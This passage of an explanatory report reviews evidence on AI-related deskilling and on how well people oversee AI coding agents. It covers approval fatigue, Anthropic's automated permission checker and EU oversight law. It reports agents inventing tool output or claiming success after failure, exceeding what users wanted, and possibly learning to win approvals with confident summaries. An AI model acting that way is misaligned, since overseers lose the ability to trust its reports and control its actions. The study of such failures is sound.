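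Engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). However, the engineers chose how to use it, so those who understood Trio quickly may have needed only an explanation, while those who were already lost may have asked for the code.

Random assignment makes this good evidence of a failure to acquire skill, but not of skill decay, because nobody knew Trio beforehand. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the AI users would have caught up with another week of work.

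### Answers and hints in mathematics

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a larger trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that could give them the answers. Another used the same model, instructed to guide them with hints. A third practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam unaided. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reviews the results, as does Fan.

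| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice scores with AI | Exam scores without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

If the students without AI had averaged 60 points in the exam, the students with the open chatbot would have averaged about 50. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have expected the chatbot group to do better.

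The researchers detected no such harm among students who used the guided tutor. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but when its users took the exam alone, they did not do measurably better than students who had no AI. The trial gives schools a reason to avoid the open chatbot, but only a weak reason to buy the tutor.

Some learners do gain from AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) comes closest to meeting every condition. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of the 211 students access to an AI assistant during a learning session. All the students took supervised tests before the session, after it and again a week later. Students without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations, and those with it improved by about a quarter more. A smaller advantage remained after a week. Excluding students who broke the rules during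 the first test lowers the estimated advantage to as little as 0.15 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them.

Fan reports that the gains in this experiment went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the AI. The engineers showed a similar pattern, and the same doubt applies here because the students chose how to use the AI.

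Fan also reviews two less encouraging results. Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested students in Beijing, ran trials with 1,222 people in total and found that AI help lowered people's later performance without it, mostly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

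Studies in which people choose whether to use AI are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, while the others solved 3.86. But people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so part of the gap may have existed from the start.

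### Workers who kept what they learned

The best evidence that people can learn a job from AI comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

Tsipursky reports that agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains when it stopped working and they had to manage alone. The less experienced agents also seemed to have picked up ways of talking to customers that the best agents used. Outages are a convenient test of unaided skill because nobody times them to suit the agents. But outages are short, and agents may simply remember good replies they read earlier that day.

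The suggested replies were ready-made answers, much like those from the chatbot that harmed the mathematics students. Tsipursky thinks the outcomes may have differed because an agent could edit the reply, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next caller, while a student who copied a solution skipped the practice the exercise was meant to provide. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

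Trainee doctors may also benefit, though the evidence is thin. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI and three who learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided procedures after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to spend about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, but the researchers had no inspection time for 38% of patients.

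The result is less firm than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the study compared only three doctors with three others. They were not assigned at random or tested beforehand. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates among trainees that range from 14% to 36%, so one unusually careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reviews five randomized trials, none of which established how using AI during training affects later unaided work, and calls this the priority question for research.

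*Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports a similar result from surgery. Trainees learned to stitch kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI system displayed the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed other trainees on six measures in the final test, when the display was off. The display had guided them during training, but they had still made the stitches themselves.

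### Pilots and accountants after years of automation

All these studies cover days, months or a few years. For longer exposure, researchers have to look at older kinds of automation.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then relied on autopilot for much of their flying during most of their careers. Macnamara and colleagues report that the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was rusty but largely intact, while their thinking skills had declined much more. Many had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next, making planned changes along the route, and recognizing and handling instrument failures.

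This fits the theory that thinking skills fade faster than physical ones. But the researchers tested the pilots only after years of automation. Without scores from early in their careers, or from similar pilots who had kept flying by hand, it is hard to tell how much skill each pilot had lost. Some may never have been good at tracking their position.

The accountants are a more complete case of lost skill, although their software was not AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a group who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. They had once done these tasks themselves, so this looks like decay rather than a failure to learn. But the study covers a single group with no comparison, and it doesn't show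 how quickly they relearned the work, so it is hard to judge how much skill they had lost.

### What separates harm from no harm

| People | Skilled at the task beforehand? | What the machine did | How the study compared them | Later performance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors | Yes | Marked possible polyps | Before and after, no comparison group | Worse |
| Experienced Norwegian doctors | Yes | Marked possible polyps | Before and after, no comparison group | No clear change |
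| Software engineers | Not with this library | Wrote code or explained it | Random groups | Worse |
| Mathematics students, open chatbot | Still learning | Gave answers | Random groups | Worse |
| Mathematics students, guided tutor | Still learning | Gave hints | Random groups | No clear difference |
| Contractor and Reyes's students | Still learning | Explained or wrote text | Before and after, random groups | Better |
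| Support agents | Some were | Suggested replies | During outages, not random | Better |
| Endoscopy trainees | No | Marked possible polyps | Afterwards only, groups not random | Better |
| Airline pilots | Yes | Did much of the flying | Afterwards only | Thinking skills much worse |
| Accountants | Yes | Did routine tasks | Afterwards only, no comparison group | Had forgotten several tasks |

Experts can lose skills when they work with AI, as the accountants did, but they have the advantage of having already learned the job. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, analysed the records of 10,419 competitive programmers. For most of them, practice that showed signs of heavy reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement, but this was not the case for those on the rosters of elite contests. The elite programmers may have used AI differently, or they may have been likely to improve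 anyway.

People can also be experts in one part of their job and novices in another. The engineers were competent in Python but beginners in Trio. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that doctors with decades of experience may still be novices with a rare disease. It also describes the danger of "mis-skilling", in which a person learns something false from the AI's mistakes. Tests of lost skill could miss this, because a trainee who has learned a wrong rule may still be quick and confident without the AI.

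The difference between answers and hints has the best experimental support, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned which one people got. But people can click through hints until the answer appears, or ask for an answer and then check every step. Fan therefore separates the help a system is designed to give from the thinking a person does. Researchers have randomly assigned the system's design in a few trials, but none of the trials Fan reviews randomly assigned how people think. Coaching also backfired in the idea-listing experiment by Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, where people had only a few minutes to use it.

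Asking AI for feedback might work better than asking for either. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. A beginner poet could similarly write a stanza first, then ask a chatbot which line is weakest.

Continued unaided practice seems the most obvious way to protect skills, but the evidence for it is mixed. The accountants, who had no such practice for ten years, and the pilots, who had little, fit this explanation. The colonoscopy studies don't. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later procedures without AI, and their detection rate fell. The Norwegian doctors used AI for every procedure in the middle phase and showed no clear loss. Either the fall in Poland had another cause, or switching back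 and forth is itself harmful, because doctors who expect AI help with some procedures may search less carefully in the others.

### Practice without AI as a remedy

None of these studies assigned some people to scheduled practice without AI and compared them with people who used it all the time. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The alternating days in Poland happened to resemble scheduled practice, but every doctor followed the same kind of schedule, so nobody can tell whether they would have done worse with AI every day.

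Regulators have acted without such a test. After a rise in near misses and other signs that pilots' manual skills were declining, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots periodically fly by hand on most flights, according to Macnamara and colleagues. American reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts for a similar reason. Both are reasonable precautions, but flying by hand on a clear day mainly exercises the skills that Casner's pilots had kept. To practise the skills they had lost, pilots would have to work out their position and next steps themselves, or deal with a failed instrument in a simulator.

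A proper trial would randomly assign doctors to use AI always, never, or on all but one day a week, and would test them all without AI at the start and every few months. It would need about 3,400 procedures without AI in each group to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 25%, and more to account for differences between doctors.

Practicing without AI also leads to worse results if the AI is good. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. At those rates, a doctor who worked one day in five without AI would miss adenomas in about 16 more of every 1,000 patients than one who always used it. The difference could be much smaller for experienced doctors, since those in Norway found polyps in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and in 26.7% while they used it.

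## Whether people can still oversee AI when they rely on it

A person can keep every skill she needs to check a machine and still miss its mistakes, because she isn't looking, runs out of time or can't tell what it has done. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to tidy up a software project. The agent runs 60 commands in half an hour, and the 41st would delete a folder that another team still uses. To save the folder, she has to do four things:

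1. Notice that command among the other 59.
2. Understand that the folder is still in use, which the command itself doesn't show.
3. Have the authority to refuse, and a button that works.
4. Refuse before the command runs, because she may not be able to get the folder back.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why agents make oversight harder. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. The details needed to understand a command may be spread across several programs, and the agent's own account can be wrong, since agents sometimes invent a tool's output or report success after a failure. The programmer can refuse a command, but refusing sets back a job she wants finished. Waiting for her at each step takes away much of the agent's speed, but without those pauses a mistake can spread through later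 steps before she sees it.

She can't make up for this by checking only the finished project, because it might work perfectly without the other team's folder.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that careless approvals could make future agents harder to oversee. Some steps in their argument have much better support than others.

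| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Agents give their users more to read and approve than they can manage | Interviews with developers and their own accounts |
| Users start to approve on superficial cues, such as a fluent summary | Experiments and records of real use |
| They lose track of the work and, in time, the skill to judge it | Mixed results from other tasks, such as colonoscopy; an analogy for people who oversee agents |
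| Developers treat the approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent | A plausible inference from the way developers use human feedback |
| The next agent is better at winning approval, so users check even less | An analogy with flattery, since people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them |

The last two steps form a feedback loop. Suppose tired users approve a plan 80% of the time when the agent's description lists the risks, but approve the same plan 97% of the time when the description is short and confident. A developer who rewards approval will train the agent, perhaps unintentionally, to write short, confident descriptions, even though the plan is no safer.

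Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not measure it. They also see a further loss of human correction as developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. That trend should weaken this particular loop, however, because tired users' approvals would matter less.

The evidence for the third step is also weaker than their slogan suggests. They cite the EEG study of people writing essays with ChatGPT, which is too weak to establish a lasting loss. The studies of doctors and students are more informative, but looking for polyps with AI is a different job from supervising an agent as a programmer.

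Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. To the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, they agree that these would help, but point out that a tired user would still have to read the explanations.

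The remaining objection is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such an agent, and that training on human preferences can't reliably produce one if people prefer answers that make them less sceptical. This is persuasive for now, but checking every step can be a waste of time even if an agent is imperfect.

### Bugs that pass the tests

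In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a bug that made the automatic tests fail in two, and had a silent bug, one that passed the tests, in the other two.

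The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants fixed the silent bug in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks (51%) in the second round. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the bug survived, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

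In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and know something was wrong. The researchers tracked how far people got with such checks.

| Stage | Number of the 71 tasks with a silent bug |
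|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the bug | 35 |
| Recognized the bug from the evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the bug | 26 |

Participants fixed two more bugs by other routes. The biggest drop is between the first two rows, where people checked only in a general way, such as by asking the agent to "check" its own code. This doesn't fit the usual picture of complacency, because most of these people did look, but not at anything that could have shown them the problem.

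Skill seems to have helped. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent bugs, the intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the idea that people will learn to oversee agents just by using them. The improvement in the second round suggests that people can adapt when someone shows them what they missed, but they may simply have learned to expect a trap.

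A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent bug 12 times out of 24 when it came straight after a task with failing tests, but 1 time out of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Poor oversight would be hard to detect by monitoring the overseer's body. The researchers recorded participants' eye movements and heart rates, but neither reliably predicted who would catch a bug. Time was a better sign, as people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent bug and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They also spent more of their time not typing when they fixed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

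The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The bugs also varied a lot in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. No group checked code written by a human programmer, so the study doesn't show that people are worse at overseeing an agent than at reviewing a colleague's work. It also took place in a single session, so it cannot show whether people get worse at oversight after months of doing it.

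### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of requests to run a command. This suggests that users read plans more closely, but they can reject a plan just because they prefer a different design.

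An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives much better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

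Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A human reviewer would have added very little to the checker. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the checker missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Multiplying the two overall failure rates, as if they were independent, would therefore overestimate how safe the checker and reviewer are together.

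Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the checker, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, so real users might be more careful with their own files. However, many users have opted out of the requests, and Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

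Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. But users chose which mode to use and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### Overload and "brain fry"

People may also fail to check because they have too much to oversee. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, which defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it.

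According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), people were asked whether they had ever felt this way, so the figure doesn't mean that 14% of them are exhausted at any one time.

The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that workers whose jobs required a lot of close AI oversight put in 14% more mental effort and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People felt most productive using three AI tools at once and less productive using more than four. Workers with brain fry also reported 39% more major errors.

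But people in the survey who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower. This fits the view that the strain of using AI depends on how the work is divided, since handing over a dull task is different from supervising several agents.

All of these figures, including those for errors, come from workers' own reports. People with demanding jobs may oversee more AI and also be more tired for other reasons, so the survey can't show that the oversight caused the fatigue. The researchers came from the University of California, Riverside, and Boston Consulting Group, a firm that sells advice on introducing AI.

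Overload and complacency both lead reviewers to approve requests without reading them, but the two feel very different. An overloaded reviewer may want to read every request but can't keep up, and she probably knows she is tired. A complacent reviewer may feel fine and have attention to spare, but she has stopped expecting the machine to fail.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment could have happened because testers were worn out after 50 harmless requests, or because they had concluded that the requests were always harmless. A break would help tired testers but might do nothing for the others.

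### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A chatbot that writes poems would not normally count as one. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

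- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

These duties closely match what the programmer needed to save the folder. The article covers timing less fully, although a stop button helps only if someone presses it soon enough. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

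*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

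Being aware of automation bias may not do much to reduce it. Gan and Gan cite the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey as evidence that training and instructions have not prevented it. They also point out that the Act requires organizations to choose competent overseers but does not explain how they should stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

### When a human in the loop becomes an excuse

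Requiring someone to check an AI system can do harm if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He argues that most research finds people unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies blame the officials who use the algorithms.

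Suppose a benefits agency considers software that wrongly rejects 100 of every 10,000 claims. If managers assume that staff will catch 90% of these errors, they expect 10 wrong rejections and may approve the software. If staff catch only 14%, about the same share as Anthropic's testers did, 86 people are wrongly denied benefits. The reviewers still prevent 14 wrong rejections, but the agency might not have bought the software if it had known how few errors they would catch.

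Green proposes that a government agency should first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. He doesn't want to ban all algorithms from government or leave the decisions to them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

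The programmer could easily end up in this position. The record would show that she approved the command that deleted the folder, but not that it was the 41st request she had received in half an hour or that the request didn't mention the other team.

One reply to Green is that the AI Act relies on more than the overseer. Article 14 puts the first duty on the company that designs the system, and treats oversight as a way to reduce risks that may remain after the Act's other requirements are met. A company that sold a system nobody could follow would break this rule even if its customers approved every output. This is a good answer to the charge that such laws shift responsibility onto the user. But Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could provide a clear screen and a stop button without showing that they help overseers catch errors,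 a gap that Green's demand for evidence would fill.

Elish's idea also has limits, because operators sometimes have real control. The driver in the Philadelphia crash had been drinking and was speeding, so it would be odd to say she merely absorbed the blame for her car. The San Antonio driver is a harder case. He chose to look at the screen, but nobody had told him that the car might not brake for a stopped vehicle at that speed. Investigators can hold operators responsible for what they could have done and still ask why the designer gave them a job that people so often fail at.

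### Measuring the ability to check

Gan and Gan propose that organizations should measure how well their staff can check work without the automated checker, and set a minimum. Their model comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell two kinds of cases apart. It measures this with a score called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

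Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is about −1.645. The second term is needed because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, which would be useless.

Squaring the score gives the amount of information the reviewer has. If the staff and the checker draw on independent evidence, their amounts add up. In one of Gan and Gan's invented examples, the staff wrongly flag 5% of sound work:

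| | Errors caught | *d*′ | *d*′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 50% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Staff with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Target for staff alone | 90% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

The checker contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25, more than twice as much as the staff do. When the checker is down, the staff would need about three times as much information as they have now to catch 90% of errors. An organization could not learn either fact from the 91.1% alone.

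If a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to have an effect, staff must start with 1 ÷ *q*^(*L*−1) times the skill they need. In the earlier example, this is 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, which is a 37% reserve.

An organization can partly make up for weak staff during an outage by asking them to flag more work. In the example with the best checker, staff catch only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, while flagging 5% of sound work. If they were allowed to flag 20% of sound work, they would catch 50.6% of errors, but someone would have to deal with four times as many false alarms.

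The model also shows why an organization may keep too little skill if other people bear some of the harm from its mistakes. With the middling checker, an organization that bears all of the harm keeps enough skill to catch 50% of errors at the start of an outage, while one that bears 30% keeps enough to catch 23%.

All of these figures come from simulations. The calculations also assume that the staff and the checker make different mistakes, but in Anthropic's experiment people did worst on the commands that the machine also missed. Gan and Gan recognize that overlapping errors would undermine the model. They suggest a trial, which nobody has yet run, to test the basic idea by giving a checker to teams in random order and regularly measuring how well each team works without it.

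### Planting errors

To measure how well people catch errors, an organization needs to know where the errors are. It can plant some in otherwise sound work and see who finds them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch to another task or get more training.

Anthropic's testers would have learned something from this that they could not learn from 50 safe requests. It could also keep a complacent reviewer alert, because she would know that some of the requests are dangerous. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a machine that is made to fail deliberately, but this should matter less if reviewers know that their employer plants the errors and find out afterwards which ones they missed. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved after this kind of feedback.

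A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches, though. If she catches 15 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones would not be enough to detect the skill lost in one period of their example. People might also learn to recognize the planted errors but still miss errors that nobody thought to plant. Someone also has to make sure every planted error is removed before the work is used.

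Employers could instead watch for signs such as reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to score well on the measure. For example, a programmer who knew that her employer timed her reviews could leave one open without reading it to make it look slower.

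### Fewer approvals and more rest

If people can read only so many requests carefully, it makes sense to save their attention for the ones that matter. An agent could read files and run tests without asking, but need permission to delete anything outside its own project. It could also present related changes together once they are finished, so that the reviewer can see what they are for.

People seem more willing to engage with a plan than with single commands, judging by Anthropic's figures on rejected plans. But the agent may not follow the plan they approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. It might be sensible to have people review the plan and also require the agent to stop before any step that can't be undone.

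Rotation may reduce fatigue and help reviewers keep their skills. Reviewers could take turns on long jobs, or alternate between working with the agent and doing the same kind of task alone. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not gain from finishing it quickly, which would remove the programmer's reason to approve the 41st command without checking it. This would take extra work, since a second programmer would have to learn enough about the project to judge the commands.

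Most of these ideas come from research on older kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on people who oversee agents. The closest evidence is Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, in which making people think first reduced over-reliance on bad advice but did not improve overall accuracy.

### Letting a machine do the checking

The other option is to stop asking people to read routine requests. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have by default sent the agent's actions through the automated checker, which blocks any it classifies as dangerous. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user.

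If the experiment is a fair guide, this is much safer than relying on a typical tester, who let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands. Its success rate also stayed the same however long the session was. Anthropic reports that business users who adopt it produce about 25% more code changes. More changes mean more chances for something to go wrong, but a 25% rise would not come close to cancelling an almost eightfold improvement.

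In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these misses, it usually identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the old branches" and mean only the copies on her own computer. She is best placed to catch this mistake because she knows what she meant. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to systems in use.

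Users now have to decide how far to rely on the checker, which will be just as hard as deciding how far to rely on the AI. They rarely see the dangerous actions the checker lets through, and they have less reason to look for them as it becomes more reliable.

Claude Code returns to manual approval when the checker has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress. A user who has gone hours without reading approval requests then has to start reading them again, just after the agent has repeatedly attempted actions that the checker blocked as dangerous.
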